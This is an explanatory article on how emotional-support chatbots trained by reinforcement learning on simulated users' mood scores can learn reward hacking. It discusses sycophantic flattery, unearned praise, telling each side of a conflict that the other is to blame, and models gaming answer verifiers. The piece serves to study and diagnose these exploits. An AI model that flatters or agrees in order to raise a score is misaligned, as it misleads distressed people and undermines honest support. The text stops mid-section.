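# How emotional-support models exploit the mood scores of simulated users during reinforcement learning

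## How a simulated user's mood becomes a training reward

Emotional-support chatbots are language models that hold comforting conversations with people in distress, for example after a quarrel, a setback at work or a break-up. Their support can include advice, but it is closer to what a friend or relative gives than to professional counselling. Many developers have built these chatbots by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate transcripts of supportive conversations. However, good transcripts are scarce, and a model trained by imitation gets no information about how its own replies affect people. Reinforcement learning is an alternative in which the model practises whole conversations and a score for each one determines how its behaviour changes.

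Training a chatbot on real people in distress would be slow and hard to justify, so developers use a simulated user, a second language model prompted to play a person seeking support. According to *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), developers increasingly rely on simulated users for both training and evaluation. In one design, the simulated user reports a mood score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the chatbot's reward is the score at the end of the conversation. The aim is to leave a real person better off, including after the conversation ends, but the chatbot may find ways of replying that raise the score without giving better support. These are exploits, whether or not the model represents them as tricks.

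There is little direct evidence about these exploits, and much of it comes from one system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), describe how they trained a small open model using a simulated user's mood as the reward.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot being trained is called a policy, a rule for turning the conversation so far into a reply. The chatbot's language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and samples from them, so the same opening can lead to sympathy on one attempt and a list of tips on the next. One complete practice conversation is called a rollout. After each rollout, the training program receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make replies from high-reward conversations more likely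 and those from low-reward conversations less likely.

In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the policy earns with them. Each update then has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta),$$

which is a small step in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, with $\alpha$ controlling the size of the step. No term in this formula describes good support. If praise raises the reward, the policy will praise more. If careful questions raise it, the policy will ask more of them.

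A training algorithm needs a baseline to compare rewards with, because a reward of 0.7 is good for a policy that usually gets 0.4 but poor for one that usually gets 0.9. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares the rewards for replies with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and limits the size of each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues trained models with both.

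The word "verifiable" in RLVER's name comes from mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning had already worked well and where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code to see whether it passes the tests. Wang and colleagues apply the word to mood scores because a fixed sequence of written reasoning steps, which a reader can inspect, leads to each score, and because RLVER uses no separately trained reward model, whose workings would be opaque. The analogy is only partial, because a mood score has no correct answer independent of the checker, as a sum does. A language model produces the score, which can be compared mainly with the script that the same model is acting out.

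### Writing the script

The simulated user in RLVER comes from SAGE, a simulator that much the same team had built to test language models. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had eighteen models talk to simulated people in distress and ranked the models by the simulated people's final mood scores. The paper's closing plans included training models directly on this feedback, which RLVER does with the simulator's prompts largely unchanged.

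Before any conversation starts, a language model writes a script for the person it will play, beginning with a persona. The program draws seeds at random from prepared pools: a few character traits, an age, and three sentences the person might say to friends. For emotional support, Zhang and colleagues added traits such as anger, suspicion and anxiety to the pool. The model uses these seeds to create a name, an occupation, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking.

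The second part is the background. The program supplies an event topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and a hidden intention, which is what the person wants from the conversation and is never shown to the policy. The scripts draw on eight such intentions, including a wish for sincere praise and a wish for advice that solves the problem. The model writes a detailed story around the topic and intention, with a cause, a timeline, the person's thoughts at each stage, the conflict, and the remedies the person has tried without success.

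The script also contains reaction rules, which affect the reward most directly. The model writing the script must specify in advance which kinds of reply will fit the hidden intention and raise the character's mood, and which will miss it and lower the mood. Much of the scoring is therefore set before the policy replies. Zhang and colleagues also instruct the model to put the hidden intention ahead of any search for specific advice.

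### One turn of the conversation

Once the policy has sent a reply, the simulator runs two prompts in succession. In the first, the language model acts as an analyst of the character's emotions. Its input is the persona, the background with its reaction rules, the conversation so far and the current mood score. It works through five items in a fixed order:

1. what the reply is trying to express;
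2. whether the reply fits the purpose of the conversation and the hidden intention, and where it misses;
3. what passes through the character's mind on reading it;
4. how the character feels about the reply;
5. a positive or negative number for the change in mood, between −10 and +10.

The number comes last, so the model produces it after it has already written out a judgement of fit and an imagined reaction. The program then updates the score. If $e_{t-1}$ is the score before the reply and $\Delta_t$ the change, the new score is

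$$e_t = \min(100, \max(0, e_{t-1} + \Delta_t)).$$

The outer part of this formula clips the result to the range from 0 to 100. The prompts give that range but don't specify what happens when a change would take the score outside it, so the clipping is a natural inference.

The second prompt uses the score to generate the character's next message. The language model now plays the character, using the same persona and background, the first four items of the analysis, and a description of the current mood. When the score is between 70 and 100, the mood is high and the character responds warmly. Between 40 and 70 the character has no strong feelings about the conversation, and between 10 and 40 the responses turn negative. The language model chooses an attitude, a goal, a tone and the content of the message, which it keeps short. The message may hint at what the character needs but must not reveal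 the hidden intention, which the policy has to infer from the character's responses.

Zhang and colleagues show how replies change a simulated user's mood by comparing four models' responses to the same message. The user, whose mood is 40, says they have been going to many events lately but something always feels missing. GPT-4o suggests that the person may be searching for a deeper connection and offers to talk about what is missing, which raises the mood to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's much longer reply compares the feeling to a gap in its own data and lists possible causes. The mood drops to 30, and the user complains that the analogy sounds impressive but does not reach the loneliness of coming home to an empty house. DeepSeek-R1's reply lowers the mood by five points, while o3's, which describes several kinds of "gap" and suggests some exercises, raises it by five. A single reply can therefore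 separate two models by 20 points, the largest difference that the scale of changes allows.

### From mood score to reward

The reward for a conversation is the final mood score on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100},$$

where $T$ is the last turn. Wang and colleagues also write that the current score serves as a per-turn reward for intermediate optimisation steps, but in their account of the experiments they describe only the final score, which they apply to the whole dialogue.

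A conversation can end in several ways. When its mood score reaches 100, the simulated user may thank the policy and say goodbye. Below 10, it no longer wants to talk and also says goodbye. Wang and colleagues' description of the training loop adds a minimum threshold, such as a score of 0 or less, at which the program ends the conversation. The program also limits the number of turns, but the paper is inconsistent about the limit. The main text gives a maximum of ten turns, while the list of training settings in the appendix gives eight. The team probably used the appendix's number, since the appendix also records the other settings of the runs.

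The starting score is uncertain too, because Zhang and colleagues define an initial value $e_0$ for each simulated user without giving a number. The comparison above starts at 40, the lower edge of the neutral band, which is a reasonable value for working through the arithmetic.

Suppose the simulated user is an employee whose boss cut them off in a meeting and said their idea lacked depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise. Wang and colleagues published a conversation with this premise, but the replies and changes in the table are illustrative.

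| Turn | What the policy's reply does | Change | Mood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40 |
| 1 | Offers general sympathy | +3 | 43 |
| 2 | Lists tips for the next meeting | −6 | 37 |
| 3 | Asks what happened and listens | +5 | 42 |
| 4 | Praises the courage it took to speak up | +9 | 51 |
| 5 | Praises the employee's expertise | +8 | 59 |
| 6 | Suggests that part of the boss's criticism may be fair | −4 | 55 |
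| 7 | Says that feeling hurt makes sense | +7 | 62 |
| 8 | Praises again and promises to stand by them | +9 | 71 |

The reward is 0.71. As long as the mood score stays within its range, the reward equals the starting score plus the sum of the changes, divided by 100, so no single reply can raise or lower it by more than 0.10. In turn 2, the simulated user's score drops into the negative band, where the user would answer more coldly, but the drop does not reduce the final reward if later replies make up the loss.

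Suppose the boss's criticism really was partly fair, and a real employee would have benefited from hearing that. If the policy had said in turn 6 that the boss was wrong, the simulated user's mood might have changed by +6 instead of −4. With the other changes the same, the conversation would have ended at 81 and earned a reward of 0.81. An algorithm that compares the two rollouts will make the flattering reply more probable. This is an argument from the design of the reward, and it does not establish how often such a choice arises in training. A simulated user with a different hidden intention, such as wanting help with self-reflection, might have welcomed the candid remark.

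Starting from 40, the mood score reaches 100 after six replies in a row with the maximum change of +10. To reach 100 in eight turns, the policy needs an average of 7.5 points per reply, and in ten turns it needs an average of 6. Three replies at −10 lower the score from 40 to 10, and a fourth brings it below the point at which the simulated user leaves. With so few turns, there is little room for a reply that is unwelcome at first but helps later.

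### What the number stands for

SAGE's prompt defines the score more narrowly than the everyday word "mood" suggests. The score combines emotion with participation in the dialogue, and it represents whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". Zhang and colleagues tell the simulated user that the conversation is a heart-to-heart talk and that the user's goal is emotional satisfaction through talking. None of the five items in the analysis covers whether the character's situation has improved, or how they will feel the next morning. A character could therefore score high while still in serious trouble if they are absorbed in a pleasant conversation, or score low after hearing an uncomfortable truth that they will later be glad of.

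The definition does allow the quality of advice to affect the score. If the hidden intention is to get advice that solves the problem, the judgement of fit in the second item should depend on whether the advice looks useful. But the language model judges usefulness in character, as it reads the advice, and no later event can correct that judgement.

The policy's prompt also emphasises the user's mood. Wang and colleagues present the policy as a friend who is good at making people feel better, give it the goal "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer", and ask for warm, casual replies. The SAGE benchmark gives the models it tests a different, one-sentence prompt that mentions both making users comfortable and happy and giving them the help they need. The training prompt doesn't mention help. Because the instruction and the reward agree, a policy that learns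 to please the simulated user is doing what its developers literally asked. This makes the exploit harder to recognise than one in which a model visibly disobeys its instructions to gain reward.

### The RLVER training runs

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They chose it partly because it had no special training in emotional support, so any improvement would come from the reinforcement learning. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, both covering the same eight hidden intentions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, played the simulated user in training and in the main test.

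Wang and colleagues trained the model on batches of 32, using one rollout per scenario for PPO and four for GRPO. They ran each algorithm in two formats: a plain format, in which the model replied directly, and a think-then-say format, in which it wrote private reasoning before each reply. In the think-then-say format, the model received zero reward if it failed to mark the reasoning off from the reply.

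The team anticipated reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task the reward stands for. They argue that a wide range of simulated people makes it harder for the policy to exploit one uniform set of preferences. They also added two terms to the training objective to keep the policy from fitting the simulator's quirks. One, entropy regularisation, encourages varied output, and the other makes the policy imitate replies in proportion to their reward. These measures may well make it harder to succeed with a single stock phrase, but they do not change how the score is defined, so a habit that pleases most of the 500 characters still raises the reward.

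Training with PPO and think-then-say raised the model's average final score on the 100 test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2; the other three combinations of algorithm and format reached between 61.7 and 72.0. The share of conversations that ended with the mood at its maximum rose from 2% to 42%. The share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, so the untrained model had driven most of its simulated users away. On the same test, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 79.9 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4, so a small model had come close to the best commercial systems of that time.

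The gain extended partly to small talk. Wang and colleagues built a second set of scenarios in which the simulated user wants an everyday chat, and the same trained model scored 62.1 on them, up from 37.8 before training. Its general abilities changed little. Its accuracy went from 77.8% to 76.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 26.7% to 28.0% on a programming benchmark, and from 70.4% to 68.6% on a test of following precise instructions.

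*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has since appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference version lists two more authors, and its abstract reports the same rise from 13.3 to 79.2.

The rise is too large to be due to chance, and the test scenarios were new to the policy. But DeepSeek-V3 produced the simulated user's mood scores in both training and testing, with the same definition of mood and the same kinds of hidden intention. The 79.2 therefore measures how well the policy raises this particular simulator's mood scores in unfamiliar scenarios. The policy could have reached that score by learning to give better support or by learning which responses this simulator rewards.

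## When a higher mood score does not mean better support

Separating three quantities helps distinguish a model that gives better support from one that has become better at raising the simulator's score. The first is the score that the simulated user reports, which is the only one the training program receives. The second is how a real person in the same position would feel on reading the reply. The third is whether that person ends up better off, including in how they cope and what they decide to do after the conversation.

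One exploit depends on the simulator mispredicting how a real person would feel. Suppose a simulated user writes that his father is having a biopsy on Thursday and that he can't sleep. The chatbot replies that everything will be fine, and the user's mood score rises by six points. A real son might well feel brushed off, because the chatbot cannot know the biopsy result.

The mood score can also mislead when it accurately reflects how a user would feel. Suppose a woman writes that she has stopped answering her sister's calls because the sister missed her birthday, and asks whether that is unreasonable. The chatbot tells her that she deserves people who turn up for her and that she has done nothing wrong. The simulated woman's mood score rises, and a real woman would probably feel better too. But if the sister had a good reason for missing the birthday, the real woman would now be less likely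 to find out. A more realistic simulator would not remove this exploit, because its mood score would also rise.

Experiments with people have found a pattern similar to the sister case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a conflict with help from either a sycophantic AI model, which readily took their side, or a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. These results concern intentions rather than actions, and some conflicts are better left unrepaired. Still, they show that people can prefer a reply that serves them less well. This makes the exploit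 plausible in systems like RLVER, but the experiments don't document it there because they did not involve a policy trained on mood scores.

### What "verifiable" and "deterministic" mean here

Many developers train chatbots using a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to predict which replies people prefer. Such a model can misjudge replies unlike those it was trained on, and the chatbot can learn to exploit these errors. Wang and colleagues present the mood score, which they call deterministic and verifiable, as a way to avoid this problem.

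DeepSeek-V3 is a large general model with broad knowledge of how people talk, so it may be harder to exploit than a small model trained on one set of ratings. A developer who suspects an exploit can also read DeepSeek-V3's written reasons for the simulated user's positive reaction to a reply.

However, only part of the process is deterministic. Once the simulator has produced a change of +5, the arithmetic always gives the same reward, but the simulator is a language model that normally samples its output, so the same conversation could get +5 on one run and +3 on the next. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, removes most of this variation. RLVER's training settings specify a temperature of 1 for the policy but don't specify one for the simulator. Even a fully repeatable score could be consistently wrong, just as a bathroom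 scale can always read two kilos light.

Readers can check the simulator's written reasons for its scores only against the script, not against a real person's reaction. With 32 conversations per step and up to eight turns in each, the simulator could write nearly 90,000 analyses by step 350 of a PPO run. Developers can spot-check them, but most of the scores will affect training before anyone has read the reasons.

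Reward hacking can occur even when a program checks answers against known solutions. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that called for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each train without finding the rule. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether each answer was right. Models without that kind of training, such as GPT-4o, did not take this shortcut.

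Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In the first, training tolerates verifier noise of up to 20%, and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the second, reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, and systematic errors in the verifier can delay learning or make it collapse. Systematic errors seem the greater worry for mood scores, because random errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, while a simulator that always overrates reassurance pushes the policy in the same direction at every update.

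### How Zhang and colleagues validated the score

The main evidence that the mood score measures something real comes from SAGE. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.818 between the score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships, especially in counselling. It covers the helper's understanding of the client, sincerity and regard, and whether that regard stays steady when the client's feelings or behaviour change.

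DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, filled in the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues gave it the simulated user's inner thoughts, asked how well they matched 12 statements from a short version of the inventory, and averaged the results of three runs. DeepSeek-V3 also played the simulated user, so it produced the mood scores, the thoughts and the questionnaire answers. It based each change in mood on those same thoughts. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the simulator is consistent with itself, which it could be even if real people reacted quite differently.

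The comparison covered ten chatbot models, several of them closely related, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. If each model counts as one data point, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be modest. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.788 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connecting the conversations were. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those criteria, and DeepSeek-V3 again gave the ratings.

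Replacing the simulator is a more independent check. When GPT-4o or either of two versions of Gemini 2.5 played the user, the ten models ranked similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 for each pair of simulators. However, the average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort that did not analyse causes. At least one of these simulators must be wrong about how much such reassurance improves real people's moods. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the user would probably learn to give more surface reassurance.

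In the one check that involved people, four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, and with the majority 90.0% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the simulator often gets feelings roughly right. However, the annotators received the same information as the simulator, including the script's rules about which replies raise the character's mood, so they were partly judging whether the simulator had followed the script. They also judged only the direction of the change, but the reward depends on its size.

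None of these checks measures whether anyone is better off. Even if real clients had filled in the questionnaire, it would still have measured how they saw the relationship.

### Why a correlation can fail under training

Even if the correlation between the mood score and good support were real and strong, it would describe models that nobody had trained to raise that score. Training a model to raise it could weaken the correlation, because a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

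Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal version for reinforcement learning. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy that the developers can measure, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is a reasonable one if

$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tilde{R}, R) = r > 0,$$

where the correlation covers the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising $\tilde{R}$ leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The two rewards can differ by any amount for behaviour that the base policy never shows, and training may lead the policy there. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars behave much as human drivers do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to raise average speed, the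 correlation broke down and total commuting time ended up longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback.

Here is how it could happen with mood scores, using invented numbers. Suppose every reply is clumsy, attentive or flattering, and nobody measures its benefit to the person during training. A clumsy reply lowers the mood score by 6 and has a benefit of 0. An attentive reply raises the score by 5 and has a benefit of 4. A flattering reply raises the score by 9 but leaves the person slightly worse off, with a benefit of −2.

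| Model | Clumsy | Attentive | Flattering | Average mood change | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 0% | −3.8 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 50% | 45% | 5% | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Strong | 20% | 70% | 10% | +3.2 | 2.6 |
| Weak, partway through training | 10% | 60% | 30% | +5.1 | 1.8 |
| Weak, after long training | 0% | 0% | 100% | +9.0 | −2.0 |

Across the three untrained models, mood scores and benefit have a correlation of exactly 1, much higher than any in the SAGE data. Yet the highest-scoring reply is the harmful one. Training the weak model improves its support at first, because it stops giving clumsy replies. Partway through training, it scores higher than the strong model but helps less, and by the end its support is worse than before training.

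*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this pattern in general terms. Optimising the proxy improves behaviour up to a threshold and then makes it worse. The reward rises throughout, so developers cannot find the threshold by watching it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related result, that even with the complete record of a training run, it can be impossible to determine which accepted answers are correct. Developers then need evidence from outside the training loop, such as human ratings.

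Optimising an imperfect measure is not always harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores shrinks very slowly towards zero. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, this correlation becomes negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the case in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors and optimisation remains useful.

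These results concern the far extremes of a measure, so they do not apply directly to a score that stops at 100. They do suggest asking whether the highest scores come more often from excellent support or from the simulator's mistakes. The RLVER experiments do not settle this question because they include no measure of benefit to real people.

### Comfort, agreement and challenge

The invented example assumes that the most pleasant reply can be the less helpful one. Psychologists have studied a milder version of that contrast. *As Strong as We Are United*, a study of women with breast cancer, uses the two-mode model of sharing emotions. In this model, a listener can offer comfort, validation and empathy, or can help the person rethink what the event means. Comfort usually works better at the start and brings temporary relief, but rethinking does more to reduce the event's unpleasant impact.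 A good supporter would therefore often comfort the person first and then help them rethink the event. A chatbot that stopped at comfort could end the conversation with a high mood score without having helped with the rethinking.

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* compared the two kinds of message after people had disclosed a stressful event. Messages that encouraged people to reappraise the event reduced their distress, while emotional support had about the same effect as no reply. The effect of a message also depended on how people had described the event. Participants felt slightly closer to the person who had sent emotional support, with an average rating of 2.73 against 2.28, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). If the difference is real, a mood score could miss progress toward a closer relationship, which RLVER's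 prompt offers as an alternative goal to a better mood.

The evidence for reframing is mixed. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation* reports a small experiment with pairs of people in which reframing had only a limited effect on mood recovery straight after the conversation. The paper suggests that the conversations may have been too short. If so, a score taken after eight turns could also miss the benefit of reframing.

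Pleasant feelings also have value. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's momentary well-being compared with spending the same time writing a journal. For someone who mainly wants to be heard, feeling better may be most of what support can offer. A chatbot can also validate feelings without taking sides. It can tell the woman that being hurt by a missed birthday makes sense without telling her that she is right to ignore her sister's calls. Endorsing her decision is riskier because the chatbot has heard only her account.

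### Whether "exploit" is the right word

"Exploit" can suggest cheating, but the policy in RLVER was instructed to improve the user's mood. The word fits the biopsy example easily, because the chatbot was supposed to make the man feel better and only the score improved. In the sister example, the woman does feel better, so the chatbot followed its prompt. One could reasonably say that the developers specified the wrong goal in the prompt and the reward.

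But Wang and colleagues describe their aim as genuine empathy, which involves more than making users feel good. One of the five abilities they assess in their models is giving practical, personalised suggestions that people feel able to carry out. It seems fairer to judge how a model habitually replies against that aim than against the wording of the prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise define reward hacking by its results, without reference to intent.

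Their definition is too narrow for this case because it requires the trained policy to do worse than the base policy. The untrained Qwen model drove away most of its simulated users, so it is a low baseline. A trained policy could easily support people better than that and still have learned to exploit the mood score by choosing flattery where candour would help more.

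## Praise, agreement and the wishes written into the script

How much flattery the mood score rewards depends on what the simulated users want from the conversation. Each RLVER script contains one of eight hidden intentions, and Wang and colleagues give the number of scenarios for each.

| What the simulated user wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
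| Guidance towards self-reflection and personal growth | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the problems behind the incident | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy with their feelings, beyond simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| An attentive listener while they pour out their feelings | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that really helps with their difficulty | 58 | 15 |
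| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 | 13 |

In 123 of the 500 training scenarios, about a quarter, the user wants agreement or praise. In 132 others, the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis. A policy that only flatters these users should score badly. The remaining 245 fall in between. A user who wants to pour out their feelings may well enjoy a listener who takes their side, even though praise does not make advice better.

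This mix is a real safeguard against a policy that agrees with everyone. It does not balance the incentives, though, because a wrong guess about the intention can cost more for one kind of reply than for another. Wang and colleagues observe that their standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses its goal. Suppose that praise adds 8 points for the 123 users who want agreement or praise and 2 points for everyone else. Suppose also that a challenging reply adds 8 points for the 132 users who want one and takes 5 points from everyone else. With these invented numbers, a policy that cannot tell the intentions apart would see average changes of

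$$\text{praise: } \frac{123 \times 8 + 377 \times 2}{500} \approx +3.5, \qquad \text{challenge: } \frac{132 \times 8 - 368 \times 5}{500} \approx -1.6.$$

A policy that recognised the 132 users, challenged only them and praised the rest would average about +5.1. The reward would therefore encourage recognising users' intentions where possible and praising users when their intentions are unclear.

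### When the user is partly at fault

Most of the eight intentions name a kind of help, such as listening or advice. Wanting to be told that one is not at fault is different because it involves a claim about what happened, which may be false. Its wording specifies only that the user believes they bear no responsibility. The prompt for the background story requires the conflict and its internal causes, so the story can easily contain evidence against the user. But the script's reaction rules follow the hidden intention, so the policy is rewarded for finding and granting the wish, regardless of the evidence.

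Suppose Tom promised his colleague Priya some sales figures by Friday but sent them on Sunday evening. Priya had already submitted their joint report without them, and their manager criticised Tom in front of the team. Tom thinks Priya should have waited, and his hidden intention is to hear that he is not at fault. The mood changes below are illustrative.

| Reply to Tom | Change in mood |
|---|---|
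| Priya should have waited, and none of this is his fault | +8 |
| Being criticised in front of everyone after working all weekend must have hurt | +3 |
| The same sympathy, plus a remark that the figures were late and that it may help to tell Priya so | −5 |

The third reply is probably the most useful to Tom, who has to keep working with Priya. The second validates his feelings without taking a side, and the simulator may well reward it, but less than it rewards agreement. If blame comes up in three of the eight replies, a policy that stays candid ends 39 points below one that agrees each time, so its reward is 0.39 lower.

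Suppose Priya is the simulated user in another scenario, with the same hidden intention. Under her script, the policy would get a higher reward for saying that Tom had let her down. The policy receives the most reward by telling each of them that the other is to blame, and because each conversation has its own score, the contradiction doesn't lower that reward.

This exploit is plausible but undocumented. Wang and colleagues report scores averaged across all eight intentions and do not record how often users in the "not at fault" scenarios really were at fault.

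### How wishes leak into the conversation

The simulated user is only allowed to hint at its hidden intention, but it often comes close to stating it. Wang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how well the simulated users' messages matched their inner thoughts and actual needs. The standard simulator scored 78.6%, so the policy could read most of what a user wanted in the messages.

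In the paper's case study, the user is the employee whose idea the boss dismissed in a meeting, and the hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel the other person's determination to support them. In one of the two published conversations, the model trained by PPO without private reasoning offers sympathy, then suggests writing up the idea so that they can go through it together. The user replies that it would feel even better to have someone "say they believe in me". The model promises its support but returns to the document. The user mentions twice more how much encouragement helps. The model then calls the idea solid and "really sharp stuff", and the user feels much better.

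The simulated user never described the idea, so the trained model had no grounds for praising it, but the user welcomed the praise. This is only one conversation, which Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate the model's practical suggestions. It does not show how common such praise is or whether the training caused it.

In the other conversation, the model trained with private reasoning does better. The user had described speaking up in a difficult meeting, and now says only that they are still not feeling confident. The model infers that they need encouragement and praises the courage it took to speak up. It also calls this leadership, which goes beyond the evidence. Like the first model, it never finds out what the idea was or whether the boss had a point.

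These conversations suggest that a policy can raise the mood score in two ways. It can work out from indirect evidence what would help and offer something that fits the facts, or it can say the words the user has just asked for. Encouraging someone who asks for it is fine, but a policy that has learned to wait for a hint and comply may do poorly with a real person who drops no hints, or who asks for reassurance when they need to hear about a mistake. A developer could tell the two behaviors apart by recording when the policy first meets the user's hidden need and whether the user had already named it.

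### What the policies learned to do more often

Wang and colleagues also tracked how the content of replies changed during training. They sorted supportive strategies into five groups: praise, deep empathy, emotional venting, advice and problem analysis. DeepSeek-V3 then read the policy's replies and listed every strategy it found in each one. For each strategy, the team calculated both its frequency and its contribution, defined as the average change in mood after replies that used it:

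$$SC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the mood score after use $i$.

At the start of training, nearly all the strategies lowered the simulated users' mood on average. Praise and deep empathy then became much more frequent, and their contributions became strongly positive. The frequency of deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in the PPO run with private reasoning, but ended at 2.1 without reasoning. The frequency of advice stayed below 1.1 in every run, although its contribution rose from −4.0 to above zero in the PPO run with reasoning. Problem analysis also remained rare.

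The units are unclear. The paper describes the frequencies as proportions of turns, but a proportion cannot be 6.53. The figures may be counts per conversation, in which case a typical eight-turn conversation would contain six or seven instances of deep empathy.

"Deep empathy" is also a broader label than it sounds. It covers restating the person's problem with empathy, inferring a hidden intention, self-disclosure that agrees with the person's view, and self-disclosure that tells a story of the supporter's own. The labelling instructions give "I feel the same way!" as an example of agreement, and a memory of crying under a quilt in the last year of high school as an example of a story. A chatbot has no school memories, so it would have to make up a story like that. When it claims that it would have reacted just as the user did, it endorses the reaction. The rise to 6.53 could reflect better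 inferences about what people need, more agreement, or both.

The venting group has a similar problem. One of its examples describes an event as malicious destruction rather than an accident, which attributes a motive to someone who isn't there to answer. None of the five groups covers asking questions, although the labelling instructions include a category for it, so the published curves cannot show whether the policies learned to find out more before taking a side.

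DeepSeek-V3 both assigned the labels and played the simulated user, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human judgement. When a reply combines praise with empathy, the whole change in mood also counts towards the contribution of each. A high contribution for praise therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3 responded well to replies containing praise, but those replies may have succeeded for other reasons.

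### Genuine empathy or flattery

Wang and colleagues interpret the curves as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward prevents the policy from exploiting. The early results offer some support for this. If the simulator had rewarded all kind words, the empathetic strategies should have raised the mood from the beginning, but they mostly lowered it. The policy had to learn to use them well, or at least in a way that DeepSeek-V3 scored highly.

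Another reading is that the policy uses praise as a shortcut to a higher mood score. Good advice requires details of the person's situation, and any advice can turn out to be wrong, but a policy can praise someone's courage or take their side after a single message. A policy that had learned to flatter would also praise more and advise little. The labels record the kind of reply the policy gave, but not whether the person deserved the praise or had good reasons for their view.

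The low frequency of advice does not settle the matter either. Only 58 of the 500 training users want advice. If the figures are counts per conversation, a policy that gave advice in all eight replies to these users and never to anyone else would average

$$\frac{58 \times 8}{500} \approx 0.93,$$

which is below the reported ceiling of 1.1. Rare advice is therefore what one would expect from a policy that had learned exactly who wanted it, as well as from one that had learned to avoid it.

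Splitting the curves by users' hidden intentions would help to decide between the two readings. If praise rose mainly in the scenarios where users want it, the policy had learned to recognise their wishes. If it rose just as much among the 132 users who want self-reflection or critical analysis, the policy had learned to praise users regardless of what they wanted. The developers know the intention behind every conversation, so they could do this without new training.

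However, even recognizing wishes perfectly would not help Tom. To test cases like his, a developer could write each "not at fault" scenario twice with the same wish, making the user blameless in one version and mostly to blame in the other. A policy that agreed equally often in both versions would be responding to the wish and ignoring the facts. People who had not seen the scripts could then judge whether the praise and agreement were deserved. Wang and colleagues publish neither comparison.

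### Telling both sides that they are right

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a related comparison to test general-purpose chatbots. It defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain around others. A chatbot can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that might challenge them.

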